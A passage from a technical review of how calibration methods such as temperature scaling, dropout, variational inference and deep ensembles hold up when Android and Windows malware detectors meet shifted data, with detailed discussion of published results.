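The method stores two numbers for every weight and can be hard to train. On test apps from the same collection as the training data, MultimodalNN, Li and colleagues' detector with five kinds of features, missed 2.2% of malware without the method and 8.5% with it.

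### Deep ensembles and weighted ensembles

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed a simpler alternative to Bayesian methods. Developers train M networks on the same data from different random starting weights and average their probabilities:

p(x) = (1/M) Σ p_m(x).

A weighted ensemble uses p(x) = Σ w_m p_m(x) instead, with weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. Li and colleagues trained ten networks for each ensemble. They do not explain how they chose the weights, but a developer could fit them on held-out apps, as is done for a temperature.

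With two classes, an ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its networks. The two are equal whenever all the networks predict the same label, so averaging lowers confidence only where they disagree. In the earlier table of four models, scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.63 give an average confidence of 0.90, the same as the ensemble's. Scores of 0.02, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.98 give an average confidence of 0.98, but the ensemble's confidence is only 0.50.

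Suppose nine of ten networks score an app from a new malware family at 0.03, and the tenth scores it at 0.60. The ensemble's score is 0.087, just below the range of 0.10 to 0.90 in which apps are referred to an analyst. If two networks scored the app at 0.60, the ensemble's score would be 0.144, and an analyst would see it. If all ten scored it at 0.03, the ensemble's score would be 0.03 however the networks were weighted.

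Agreement is likely because the networks share the same training apps, labels and list of strings, and differ in little except their starting weights.

The networks in an ensemble can agree almost completely on a wrong answer. Li and colleagues modified 1,100 malicious apps to fool a separate network that used Drebin's features, then tested their own detectors on the apps. The DeepDrebin ensemble detected none of them and had a Brier score of 1.000, so practically every network scored every app at 0. Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference did no better, and temperature scaling improved the Brier score only to 0.985. DeepDroid, which does not use Drebin's strings, still detected 85% of the same apps without any calibration. Networks that use different features can therefore disagree about apps that ten networks of the same design all misclassify.

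The ensembles did somewhat better on ordinary new malware than on deliberate attacks, which are a harder test. But on apps from another source, two measures of disagreement (the KL divergence and the standard deviation) closely followed the entropy of the average score, so they would have added little information beyond what the entropy gave.

### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of these methods on shifted data. They also compared the costs. With ten runs or ten networks, as in the malware detectors, the costs are:

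| Method | Numbers to fit | Network runs per app | Networks' worth of storage | Can verdicts change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | T, on held-out apps | 1 | 1 | No |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One set of weights, on training apps | 10 | 1 | Yes |
| Variational inference | A mean and a standard deviation per weight, on training apps | 10 | 2 | Yes |
| Deep ensemble | Ten sets of weights, on training apps | 10 | 10 | Yes |

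The benchmark covered images, text and online adverts. The researchers corrupted images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. For text, they trained on ten newsgroup topics and tested on ten others. The advert task was to predict clicks, using 37 million examples with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. They replaced categorical values with random ones at increasing rates to imitate categories that appear and disappear. They fitted every temperature on unshifted data.

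Here is the median ECE on confidence over all the shifted versions of each dataset:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.072 | 0.113 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.043 | 0.085 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | not tested in full | 0.254 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.100 |

Temperature scaling helped on the corrupted images, but less than dropout and ensembles, and its ECE rose sharply when the corruption was severe. On the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 versions, its ECE was at least 0.180, compared with 0.110 for ensembles. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, temperature scaling had a worse Brier score than nearly every method except the uncalibrated network.

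The advert task is the closest of these to malware detection, because it has two classes and many categorical features. On this task, temperature scaling gave a worse ECE and Brier score than no calibration. The ensemble had the best median Brier score (0.366, against 0.385 without calibration), but its ECE was slightly higher than the uncalibrated network's. Variational inference performed badly throughout, and the researchers could not get it to work well on ImageNet.

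Ensembles had the best results overall, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. The advantage did not come simply from having more weights, since networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under strong shift. But every method's calibration got worse as the shift increased.

### Evidence since then

More recent experiments gave much the same results for temperature scaling. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. Eight had been pretrained on satellite or aerial images. They kept the encoders fixed, trained a linear classifier on top of each, and fitted a temperature on 400 clear images. Then they added artificial clouds at five levels of severity.

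On clear images, the eight satellite encoders had an average ECE of 0.034. At the third cloud level it was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. The classifiers were nearly calibrated on clear images, so the temperature had little to correct, but the average accuracy of all 16 fell from 84% to 34% under those clouds. Temperature scaling raised the ECE of ten of the 16 classifiers. The largest increase, from 0.09 to 0.16, was for the Swin-Tiny encoder. It had probably been underconfident on clear images, so its fitted temperature would have been below 1 and made its predictions on cloudy images more extreme.

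Averaging five linear classifiers reduced the ECE for 11 of the 15 encoders tested, but never by more than 0.093 at that cloud level. All five classifiers used the same encoder's output, which limited how much they could disagree, much as a shared list of strings limits disagreement among malware detectors. Lehmann and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process, which learns a distribution over functions. It roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud, but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

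*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) reports that calibration methods designed for graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to other items, fail under shift just as ordinary temperature scaling does. However, *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) reports that temperature scaling tended to improve calibration when conditions changed within one dataset, though the evidence was too weak to support a general claim.

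Some researchers have replaced the single temperature with one that varies between inputs. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) sets it by how a prediction's confidence ranks among the others. Two apps with the same logit would get the same score, so this method cannot separate a familiar trojan from an unfamiliar harmless app. A temperature that depends on an input's distance to known examples could separate them. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested such a method on eight tasks with mostly natural shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner. The method helped considerably on mammograms, made some results worse on tissue slides and had little effect on many other tasks. For malware, it would miss new families that lie close to benign apps.

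A simpler change worked better for single networks. Roschewitz and colleagues added texture photos unrelated to the tasks to the calibration images, about one for every ten. This improved calibration on shifted images in all eight tasks, even for medical scans, but often worsened it on familiar images. One would expect this trade-off if the extra photos simply raised the temperature for every input. Detector developers could try the same with malware families kept out of training.

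Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under shift than single networks, whichever calibration method the researchers used. Fitting a temperature for each network before averaging worked better on shifted images, while fitting one temperature after averaging was often better on familiar images. A temperature fitted to the average can remove some of the uncertainty that disagreement between networks adds. The researchers drew each ensemble at random from a pool of networks with different designs, so its members could disagree more than five classifiers on one encoder.

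## What happened when detectors trained on 2014 apps met those of 2015 and 2016?

In December 2021, Li and colleagues presented what appears to be the first systematic test of calibrated malware detectors on apps that differ from their training data. A few months earlier, Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021) had posted *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, a broad study of uncertainty, but it focused on false alarms.

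Li and colleagues built 24 models from four Android detectors, using each detector without calibration and with each of five calibration methods. They tested the models on apps like the training apps, on apps from another source, and on apps from the two years after training. The newest apps are from December 2016, so the exact figures may not hold for current detectors.

### What each detector reads

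| Detector | What it reads | Type of network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | Drebin's strings from the manifest and the code, each marked present or absent | Two hidden layers of 200 units |
| MultimodalNN | How often five kinds of features occur: manifest entries, text strings such as IP addresses, system API calls, bytecode instructions and native-code instructions | Five small networks, one per kind, whose outputs feed a shared one |
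| DeepDroid | The sequence of bytecode instructions, up to 700,000 | A convolutional network, which looks for short patterns |
| Droidetec | The sequence of API calls, up to 100,000 | A recurrent network, which reads the sequence in both directions |

*Droidetec* (Ma, Ge and colleagues, 2020) describes how its detector orders an app's API calls without running the app. The detector starts from each method that no other method in the app calls, follows every call from there as deep as it goes, and records the Android API calls along the way. It then joins these sequences into one.

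Li and colleagues wrote their own versions of all four detectors. Because the graphics card ran out of memory, their DeepDroid and Droidetec cut off sequences at a length limit and ignore the rest of the app. They applied variational inference only to the last layer of Droidetec because it works poorly on recurrent layers. They also tried a fifth detector, R2-D2, but dropped it because it overfitted.

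### The baseline without shift

For the baseline, Li and colleagues used 5,560 malicious and 42,333 benign apps from the Drebin collection, which dates from before 2013. They trained on 60% of the apps, validated on 20% and tested on the other 20%. They used the validation apps to set the temperature and to choose which version of each network to keep from training.

These apps are cleaner than those in a real market. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) describes a benign set of the same size. The researchers downloaded 54,829 apps that Drebin listed as benign and rescanned them with VirusTotal. They removed the 12,496 apps (23%) that at least one antivirus engine flagged, mostly as adware or trojans. The removed apps were probably among the hardest to classify.

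All 24 models did well on the Drebin test apps, with accuracy between 98.15% and 99.44% and ECE between 0.002 and 0.015. DeepDrebin without calibration had an accuracy of 99.28% and an ECE of 0.006.

Most differences in accuracy between the versions of DeepDrebin could be chance, because an accuracy near 99.3% on about 9,600 test apps has a standard error of roughly 0.09 percentage points. The clearest exception is variational inference, which lowered accuracy to 98.88%. It wrongly flagged 0.83% of benign apps, compared with 0.31% without calibration. In a market with a million benign apps, that would mean 8,300 false alarms instead of 3,100.

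Temperature scaling lowered the NLL of all four detectors but raised the ECE of three by at most 0.003. This can happen because developers choose the temperature to minimize the NLL, not the ECE.

### Malware from another source

Li and colleagues then tested the same models on apps that the malware archive VirusShare had collected in 2013. They labelled an app malicious if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and benign if none did, and discarded the 469 apps flagged by one to three engines. This left 12,383 malicious apps and only 340 benign ones.

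The table below shows the results for DeepDrebin. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy, the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on malware and on benign apps) and the number of apps in each class.

| DeepDrebin with | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 63.96% | 0.359 | 5.52 | 0.35 | 37% | 8% |
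| Temperature scaling | 63.96% | 0.363 | 1.65 | 0.31 | 37% | 8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 74.39% | 0.274 | 1.48 | 0.20 | 26% | 7% |
| Variational inference | 82.69% | 0.210 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 18% | 8% |
| Deep ensemble | 61.76% | 0.394 | 3.43 | 0.32 | 39% | 5% |
| Weighted ensemble | 59.49% | 0.397 | 3.08 | 0.32 | 41% | 5% |

The six methods ranked very differently on VirusShare than on the Drebin test apps. Variational inference had the highest ECE on Drebin (0.012) and the lowest on VirusShare. The two ensembles were slightly better calibrated than the single network on Drebin but worse on VirusShare. A developer who chose a method by its ECE on Drebin would therefore have rejected the one that was best calibrated on VirusShare.

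The NLL is higher when wrong verdicts are more confident. Its unit is probably bits, though Li and colleagues don't state it. The highest NLL in their attack experiment is 33.22, which is −log₂ of 10⁻¹⁰, presumably the smallest probability their code allows. If the unit is bits, a detector that scores every app 0.5 has an NLL of 1. Of the 24 models, only DeepDrebin with variational inference had a lower NLL than that on VirusShare.

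A correct verdict adds at most 1 bit of loss, so nearly all of the uncalibrated detector's average loss of 5.52 bits came from the 36% of verdicts that were wrong. Those verdicts must have averaged between 13.5 and 15.3 bits each, which means the detector typically gave the true label of a misclassified app a probability below 1 in 10,000. Temperature scaling raised the typical probability to between 4% and 14%, which still left the detector at least 86% confident in the wrong answer.

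Temperature scaling reduced the NLL by 70% without reducing the ECE. Suppose a detector scores ten malicious apps, six at 0.99 and four at 0.01. Their average score is 0.598, so the ECE is 0.402. A temperature of 2 lowers the six high scores to 0.909 and raises the four low ones to 0.091. The average falls to 0.582 and the ECE rises to 0.418, while the NLL falls from 2.67 to 1.46 bits.

The results for the other detectors do not favour any one method. The table shows the ECE on VirusShare, with the accuracy in brackets.

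| Setting | DeepDrebin | MultimodalNN | DeepDroid | Droidetec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.359 (64%) | 0.306 (69%) | 0.463 (53%) | 0.389 (60%) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.363 (64%) | 0.303 (69%) | 0.460 (53%) | 0.390 (60%) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.274 (74%) | 0.361 (64%) | 0.338 (66%) | 0.344 (65%) |
| Variational inference | 0.210 (83%) | 0.414 (58%) | 0.476 (57%) | 0.315 (65%) |
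| Deep ensemble | 0.394 (62%) | 0.279 (73%) | 0.435 (57%) | 0.343 (64%) |
| Weighted ensemble | 0.397 (59%) | 0.379 (62%) | 0.350 (64%) | 0.375 (62%) |

Variational inference was best for DeepDrebin and Droidetec, an ordinary ensemble for MultimodalNN, and dropout for DeepDroid. Li and colleagues suggest that variational inference is hard to apply to every network because it needs a suitable prior. DeepDroid has the same accuracy (56.57%) and balanced accuracy (72.65%) with variational inference as with a deep ensemble. This looks like a copying error, since two different models are very unlikely to match exactly on both measures.

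Every detector had its lowest ECE in the setting where its accuracy was highest. When nearly all apps are malware and most scores are near 0 or 1, the ECE is roughly the share of malware that the detector misses. Variational inference therefore improved DeepDrebin's ECE mainly by helping it catch more malware, and the ECE doesn't measure how much better its scores indicated which predictions were wrong.

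The unweighted ECE is even less useful here, and was between 0.434 and 0.483 for all 24 models. If almost every app in every bin is malware, the gap is about 0.9 in the lowest of five bins and about 0.1 in the highest, so the average is near 0.5 however good the detector is.

### How much of the error was label shift

Malware made up 12% of the Drebin apps and 97% of the VirusShare apps. A detector that labeled every app malware would have been 97% accurate on VirusShare, so the accuracies above are hard to compare with the baseline. No app market has such a large share of malware, so the test breaks the TESSERACT rule that the share should be realistic.

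If only the share of malware had changed, DeepDrebin would have kept its baseline error rates, missing 3.9% of the malware and flagging 0.31% of the benign apps. Its accuracy would have fallen to 96.2%, but it actually fell to 63.96%.

The attack experiment provides a similar check on the ECE. Li and colleagues scored 1,100 apps from the Drebin test set, all malware of a familiar kind, before modifying them. DeepDrebin's ECE was 0.039 on these apps and 0.359 on VirusShare. The change in the share of malware therefore explains only a small part of the error on VirusShare, and most of it must come from differences between the apps.

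Those differences are partly due to time, since VirusShare collected its apps after the Drebin collection was complete, and partly due to source. In a different experiment, Chow and colleagues trained DeepDrebin on Google Play apps and measured an F1 score of 0.79 on other Google Play apps but only 0.25 on apps from other markets. A detector can therefore fail badly on apps from a new source even without any change over time.

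The large lead of variational inference depends on a test set that contains almost no benign apps. If a more realistic 10% of the apps were malware, the error rates in the DeepDrebin table would give an accuracy of 90.8% for variational inference and 91.8% for the deep ensemble, because the ensemble raised fewer false alarms. This estimate is rough, since it relies on 340 benign apps, of which the ensemble flagged about 16 and variational inference about 28.

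### The test on 2015 and 2016

The time-split test avoids this problem. It uses 129,728 AndroZoo apps, 12,735 malicious and 116,993 benign, which Pendlebury and colleagues selected for *TESSERACT*. The apps date from January 2014 to December 2016, and malware makes up between 8% and 12% of every month, so label shift can have only a small effect. If a detector is calibrated at 10% malware, a score of 0.90 should become 0.92 in a month with 12% and 0.88 in a month with 8%.

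Li and colleagues trained the models on 83.4% of the 2014 apps, validated them on 8.33% and tested them on another 8.33%. They then tested the models, without retraining, on apps from each month of 2015 and 2016 separately.

Balanced accuracy fell considerably over time, while balanced NLL and Brier score rose. The unbalanced versions of these metrics followed a similar trend. Li and colleagues attribute this to the normal evolution of software. In their talk slides, they call the change temporal covariate shift, but they did not test whether the probability of malware for a given app stayed the same.

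The calibration methods helped in different ways:

- Deep ensembles raised the balanced accuracy of DeepDrebin, MultimodalNN and DeepDroid for the first several months, but the gain then faded. Their balanced NLL and Brier scores were still better than those of the uncalibrated detectors.
- Temperature scaling left balanced accuracy unchanged, as it always does.
- Variational inference gave the best results overall, with good balanced NLL and Brier scores for DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN. MultimodalNN with variational inference had the highest balanced accuracy over time, but it was only about 80%.

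A detector that catches 62% of malware and correctly labels 98% of benign apps has a balanced accuracy of 80%, so even the best model may have missed more than a third of the malware.

Droidetec declined the most. Li and colleagues suggest that it had learned from a limited number of API functions and could not handle apps that use a wider range.

It is unclear why variational inference did better. Li and colleagues mention two possible reasons, the averaging over many sets of weights and the penalty in the loss. The penalty may help a network generalise even without the averaging. A comparison with an ordinary network trained with weight decay could separate the two effects, but they do not report one.

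### Weaknesses of the time split

Li and colleagues plot their monthly results and give only one figure for them, a balanced accuracy of about 80%. Readers can therefore see which way the scores moved, but can't calculate how much calibration error each method removed or compare it precisely with later studies. On the same apps and with the same split, Pendlebury and colleagues report that a DeepDrebin-type neural network had an average monthly F1 score of 0.64 over the 24 months. They attribute the sharp drop in the last three months partly to the small number of apps, which may also affect the ends of Li and colleagues' plots.

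The calibration apps came from the training year, so the fitted temperature is too low for later apps. The experiment does not show how well temperature scaling would work if the temperature were refitted each month on a few hundred recent labels, which is how a company might use it.

Li and colleagues also used the validation apps to choose the training stage with the highest accuracy. This tends to make errors look slightly rarer than they are, which could lower the temperature a little further.

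The shaded ranges in the plots show how much a result depends on which apps happened to be in a month, but not how much retraining the same network from different starting weights would change it. Small differences between two methods in the plots are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

The test also has only one training year. Chow and colleagues trained DeepDrebin on one year at a time from Transcendent, a collection that also comes from AndroZoo, and tested it on the following year. The average F1 scores were:

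| Training year | Test year | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2015 | 0.69 |
| 2015 | 2016 | 0.74 |
| 2016 | 2017 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 2018 | 0.82 |

The mean is 0.70, so 2014 was a typical training year for this detector, at least for accuracy. But a researcher who had started in 2016 would have seen a much steeper decline. As far as the published results show, nobody has repeated Li and colleagues' calibration test with other starting years. Chow and colleagues surveyed 42 Android datasets and found that researchers had tested only seven on more than one time split.

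The mix of app markets may also have contributed to the measured decline. About 95% of the benign apps in AndroZoo come from Google Play, but only 30% of the malware does. Much of the remaining malware comes from Anzhi and AppChina. Pendlebury and colleagues sampled AndroZoo at random each month, so their apps probably have a similar imbalance. The detectors may therefore have learned partly to recognise markets. If the mix of markets changed between 2014 and 2016, some of the decline would not be due to changes in malware.

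Finally, the test leaves out apps that one to three antivirus engines flagged, about 13% of AndroZoo. A company can't do this, because it has to judge an app before it knows how many engines will flag it. These borderline apps are probably harder to score correctly, so calibration in practice could be worse than in the plots.

### Entropy stayed low

Li and colleagues also tested whether predictive entropy can be used to identify which verdicts to distrust. At a range of thresholds, they removed every app whose entropy exceeded the threshold and measured accuracy on the rest, as if a company had referred the uncertain apps to analysts.

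They do not give the unit of entropy, but it must be bits, because their thresholds go up to about 0.9 and entropy with two classes cannot exceed 0.69 in natural units. A threshold of 0.3 bits keeps only apps on which the detector is at least 94.7% confident, whereas a threshold of 0.3 natural units would lower that minimum to 91.1%.

On the VirusShare apps, the uncalibrated detectors gave many apps an entropy of zero. Their accuracy changed little as the entropy threshold rose, so removing uncertain apps barely improved it. Calibration considerably reduced the number of apps with zero entropy. Ensembles improved the accuracy of MultimodalNN, DeepDroid and Droidetec, especially on apps with an entropy below 0.3 bits. For DeepDrebin, dropout and variational inference worked better than ensembles.

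After temperature scaling, DeepDrebin, MultimodalNN and Droidetec were almost 100% accurate at the lowest entropy thresholds, while DeepDroid became less accurate. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because temperature scaling raises the apps' entropy without changing their order, so a fixed threshold keeps fewer of them. Herzog and colleagues later avoided this problem by measuring errors against coverage, the share of apps kept.

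In the time-split test, accuracy and balanced accuracy both fell sharply as the threshold rose to admit apps with higher entropy, most of all for DeepDroid and Droidetec. Entropy was therefore somewhat informative, since verdicts with low entropy were more often right. But every model except DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN with variational inference gave most apps low entropy, even though the detectors had become much less accurate.

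The most accurate model, MultimodalNN with variational inference, had a different problem. Its accuracy was high at low uncertainty thresholds, but only because it classified most of the benign apps correctly. Its balanced accuracy was poor until the threshold approached 0.9 bits, which is high enough to keep malware predictions with scores as low as 0.68. Much of the malware it caught was among the apps it was least sure about.

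Suppose a month has 1,000 apps, 100 of them malware. With high confidence, a detector labels 880 benign apps and 35 malicious ones as benign, and 5 malicious apps as malware. It labels the other 80 apps, 60 malicious and 20 benign, correctly but with low confidence. Without referral, its balanced accuracy is 82.5%. If the company refers the 80 low-confidence apps to analysts, the detector is still 96% accurate on the remaining 920, but it catches only 5 of the 40 malicious apps, and its balanced accuracy falls to 56%. The referral would still be worthwhile because the analysts would find 60 malicious apps, but they would be confirming labels that were already correct, and the 35 missed apps would get through either way.

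Entropy also failed against deliberate evasion.

Li and colleagues conclude in their abstract that predictive uncertainty helps to make malware detection reliable under dataset shift. They conclude more cautiously from the time-split test that calibrated detectors cannot cope effectively with change over time, although variational inference is promising. The plots support the cautious conclusion better. Li and colleagues also write in their slides that uncertainty grows over time, but the measures that grew in the monthly plots, the balanced NLL and the balanced Brier score, require labels. A company could monitor entropy without labels, but the entropy plots combine all the test apps, so they do not show whether entropy rose between January 2015 and December 2016.

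## Do Windows malware detectors lose reliability in the same way?

Windows detectors have held up better than the Android detectors of 2014, at least for the first year or two after training. They have failed badly when researchers gave them a kind of program missing from their training data, such as packed files or harmless files from an unfamiliar compiler.

Windows programs come in the Portable Executable (PE) format. Many detectors describe each PE file with the 2,381 numerical features used in EMBER, a public collection of PE files. Some features count byte values, and others summarise the file's header, sections, text strings and imported functions. A Drebin-style detector ignores strings that were absent from its training data, whereas any new PE file has a value for all 2,381 features.

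### Newer files, similar programs

Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, trained detectors on EMBER files from 2017 and 2018. Their most accurate combination averaged the predictions of LightGBM, recalibrated with isotonic regression, and ten neural networks, recalibrated with temperature scaling. It correctly classified 99.51% of held-out EMBER files and 99.23% of the files in BODMAS, a collection of 134,435 Windows programs from August 2019 to September 2020.

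The error rate rose from 0.49% on EMBER to 0.77% on BODMAS, so Yumlembam and colleagues are a little generous in inferring that BODMAS involved no dataset shift. Their EMBER test files also came from a random split, which makes the first figure lower than it would be in use. Still, the loss is small by Android standards. BODMAS is 43% malware, which raises the F1 score, but the same error rates would give an F1 score of about 0.97 even at 10% malware. The Android detector DeepDrebin averaged 0.70 one year after training.

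Accuracy is a poor measure of false alarms, which many security companies want to keep at 0.1% of benign files or less. In the single-author study *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained LightGBM on the first three months of BODMAS and set a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of benign files. The table shows six of the following months. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one.

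| Month | ROC-AUC | Benign files flagged | Malware caught | Share of malware from new families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.9993 | 0.05% | 97.8% | 1.3% |
| January 2020 | 0.9995 | 0.35% | 98.5% | 1.8% |
| February 2020 | 0.9986 | 0.62% | 98.6% | 2.3% |
| May 2020 | 0.9998 | 0.05% | 97.6% | 11.9% |
| July 2020 | 0.9995 | 0.06% | 96.2% | 18.1% |
| September 2020 | 0.9997 | 0.10% | 96.2% | 11.7% |

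The detector still ranked files almost perfectly in February, but it raised six times as many false alarms as planned. BODMAS has about 5,500 benign files a month on average, so the planned rate would give five or six false alarms. The detector raised roughly 34, too many to be due to chance. A change in the share of malware can't explain the increase either, because the false alarm rate is calculated only from benign files. Some benign files must have started to look more like malware, and the effect was gone by May.

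As the false alarm rate rises, each alarm is less likely to be real. Nguyen and colleagues cite an estimate of 80 benign files on a network for every malicious one. At that ratio, if a detector catches 98.6% of malware, 92% of its alarms would be real at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, but only 67% at 0.62%. Monthly retraining cut February's false alarm rate to 0.03% but left January's at 0.34%, presumably because the data up to December contained no sign of the change in January.

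Nguyen and colleagues had warned about such thresholds in 2021. They found that earlier studies either chose the threshold on the test files, which no company can do, or did not explain how they chose it. When Nguyen and colleagues chose it on separate validation files, the share of malware caught at a given false alarm rate could differ by more than 30% from the share measured the usual way. On SOREL-20M, a collection of 20 million Windows files, their five LightGBM models together flagged 0.149% of benign files instead of the intended 0.1%, even though the researchers had aimed for 0.09% to be safe. Five neural networks flagged 0.097%.

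They then adjusted each file's score by its uncertainty, using the models' average entropy and their mutual information. One version lowered LightGBM's false-alarm rate to 0.097% and slightly raised the share of malware it caught, from 52.6% to 53.4%. The five neural networks caught 80% of malware at a false-alarm limit of 0.001%, compared with 69% for a single network on average. The last result rests on about a dozen false alarms among 2.8 million benign files, too few by Nguyen and colleagues' own rule of thumb.

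The conformal prediction audit in *VX-One*, a study by Juan Santillana, also showed a mild loss of reliability. Coverage stayed close to the 90% target for twelve weeks and fell only slightly on malware. The programs came from EMBER2024, a newer collection of 3.85 million files. Santillana trained a classifier to tell the later files from the earlier ones, and its ROC-AUC was only 0.61 to 0.64, so the files had changed, but not by much.

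### Packed programs

UCSB is a collection of mostly packed files, whose real code is hidden in a shell. On these files, the combination that Yumlembam and colleagues had trained on EMBER had a reported accuracy of 72.16% and missed 29% of the malware. The paper also gives the F1 score as 72.16%, which doesn't match its stated precision and recall. Those imply an F1 score of 82.6% and, since 68% of UCSB is malware, an accuracy of about 80%. The drop is severe with either accuracy figure.

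Time explains little of this loss of reliability, since most of the UCSB malware dates from January 2017 to March 2018, the same period as much of EMBER. The main change is that the files are packed, so their features describe the packer's shell more than the program inside it. Yumlembam and colleagues call this covariate shift because packing doesn't change whether a program is malicious. That reasoning holds for the whole file but not necessarily for its features, since a harmless and a malicious program in the same shell can have nearly the same 2,381 feature values.

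The features were still useful. When Yumlembam and colleagues trained the same kind of detector on UCSB itself, it was about 98% accurate on held-out UCSB files. The problem was mostly the relationship the detector had learned between features and labels, as with outdated string weights in Android detectors.

Yumlembam and colleagues also tested which uncertainty estimates could identify the errors. For the ten networks, they used the average entropy of the individual networks, the entropy of the average score, and the mutual information. They compared these with estimates from PriorNet, a single network that outputs two positive numbers, a and b. Its malware probability is a / (a + b). Outputs of 90 and 10 give the same probability as 9 and 1, but the larger pair indicates more certainty. Training raises the numbers for familiar files and lowers them for unfamiliar ones, so it needs examples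 of unfamiliar files. The researchers made these by slightly altering known files until a network misclassified them.

PriorNet did worse than the ten networks under shift, and Yumlembam and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar examples used to train it were the cause. This is plausible, since a packed file looks nothing like a known file with small alterations.

A conformal evaluator accepted or rejected each verdict by comparing the new file with calibration files of the predicted class. When it used ordinary probabilities for the comparison, its incorrect acceptance rate on UCSB was 22.8%, which appears to be the share of wrong verdicts it accepted. On EMBER, it accepted 106 of 1,496 wrong verdicts, or 7%. Using the entropy of the ten networks instead reduced the UCSB rate to 16%. If 28% of all UCSB verdicts were wrong, the system would still accept a wrong verdict for about 4.5% of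 files, compared with 0.03% on EMBER.

### Harmless files from an unfamiliar compiler

The cases so far mostly involved missed malware or a modest rise in false alarms. Canale produced a far larger rise in false alarms by holding back one type of benign software from a dataset of 184,103 PE files. This type consisted of 3,634 files built with Microsoft's MSVC compiler, including parts of Python, .NET and PowerShell.

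MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, caught 99.92% of malware at a false alarm rate of 0.1% on files from familiar compilers. On the MSVC files, its ROC-AUC fell to 0.958 and it scored 18% of them above 0.999. A score of 0.999 has an entropy of 0.011 bits, so no sensible referral threshold would send those files to an analyst. Even with temperature scaling, a company that wanted to limit false alarms to 1% would have to raise the blocking threshold so high that MalConv caught no malware.

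With a threshold of 0.5, MalConv flagged 29.9% of the MSVC files, compared with 0.09% of benign files from familiar compilers. A newer version that reads the whole file instead of the first 2 MB did no better. LightGBM with EMBER's features was barely affected on the same files (ROC-AUC 0.9996).

MalConv had apparently learned to recognise compilers, much as Drebin learned to recognise app markets. Canale found a similar shortcut on macOS. In the training period, 65% of the malware but none of the benign files were universal binaries, which contain code for two types of processor. A simple model based on file headers had a ROC-AUC of 0.999 on validation files. In the newest two weeks, only 17% of the malware was universal, and the ROC-AUC fell to 0.54, little better than chance.

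In a simulated company with 300 new harmless programs a day, MalConv's score produced 1.6 false alarms a day when the programs came from familiar compilers and 57 when they came from unfamiliar ones.

### When the calibration data lack a type of malware

A held-out malware type can also damage the calibration step. In *Stress-Testing Structure-Aware Calibration of Malware Graph Neural Networks under Type Shift*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this on Android apps, not Windows programs, but the mechanism isn't specific to Android. Their detector was a graph neural network that uses data on which functions in an app call which others. They removed one of four malware types (adware, downloaders, trojans and addisplay) from training and calibration, tested on benign apps and the missing type, and repeated this for each type.

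Besides temperature and Platt scaling, they fitted calibrators that also use measures of the call graph. One set of eight measures describes the graph's size and density, and another set of eight describes how it divides into clusters. The table gives the average NLL.

| Calibration | Known types | Held-out type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.503 | 0.763 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.503 | 0.789 |
| Platt scaling | 0.457 | 0.815 |
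| Logit, size and density | 0.434 | 0.929 |
| Logit, size, density and clusters | 0.463 | 1.066 |

All the calibrators improved or matched the NLL on known types and worsened it on the held-out type. Even the uncalibrated detector had a worse NLL on the held-out type than the 0.693 it would get by giving every app a score of 0.5. On that type, the uncalibrated detector was right only 58% of the time, and its confidence separated correct from wrong verdicts no better than chance.

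Label shift may cause part of the harm from Platt scaling and the larger calibrators. These calibrators fit a constant that depends on the share of malware, which was 75% in the calibration apps but 50% in the held-out test. When Zhu and colleagues compared the two largest calibrators again with 75% malware in the test, the one with clusters was still worse (1.014 against 0.908). However, it was better for one of the four types, and the uncertainty range for the average difference in the main test includes zero.

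Zhu and colleagues also tried dropping the cluster measures when an app's values lay far outside those of the calibration apps. This reduced the errors made with at least 90% confidence from 43 to 33 per 400 apps. The calibrator without cluster measures made 32, so the change mostly removed errors that those measures had introduced.

### What makes the loss mild or severe

A detector's reliability depends less on the age of the files than on whether its training data contained similar ones. The training data needs as much variety in benign files as in malware, because gaps in the benign files produce confident false alarms.

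The inputs may matter more than the type of model. LightGBM handled the new compiler and MalConv didn't, but they also use different features, so the test doesn't show whether tree models are safer. Other results suggest that tree models aren't safer. LightGBM was part of the combination that failed on packed files, and on SOREL-20M it kept to its false alarm limit less well than the neural networks. On network traffic, *VX-One* found that calibration collapsed for both tree models and neural networks when new attacks appeared.

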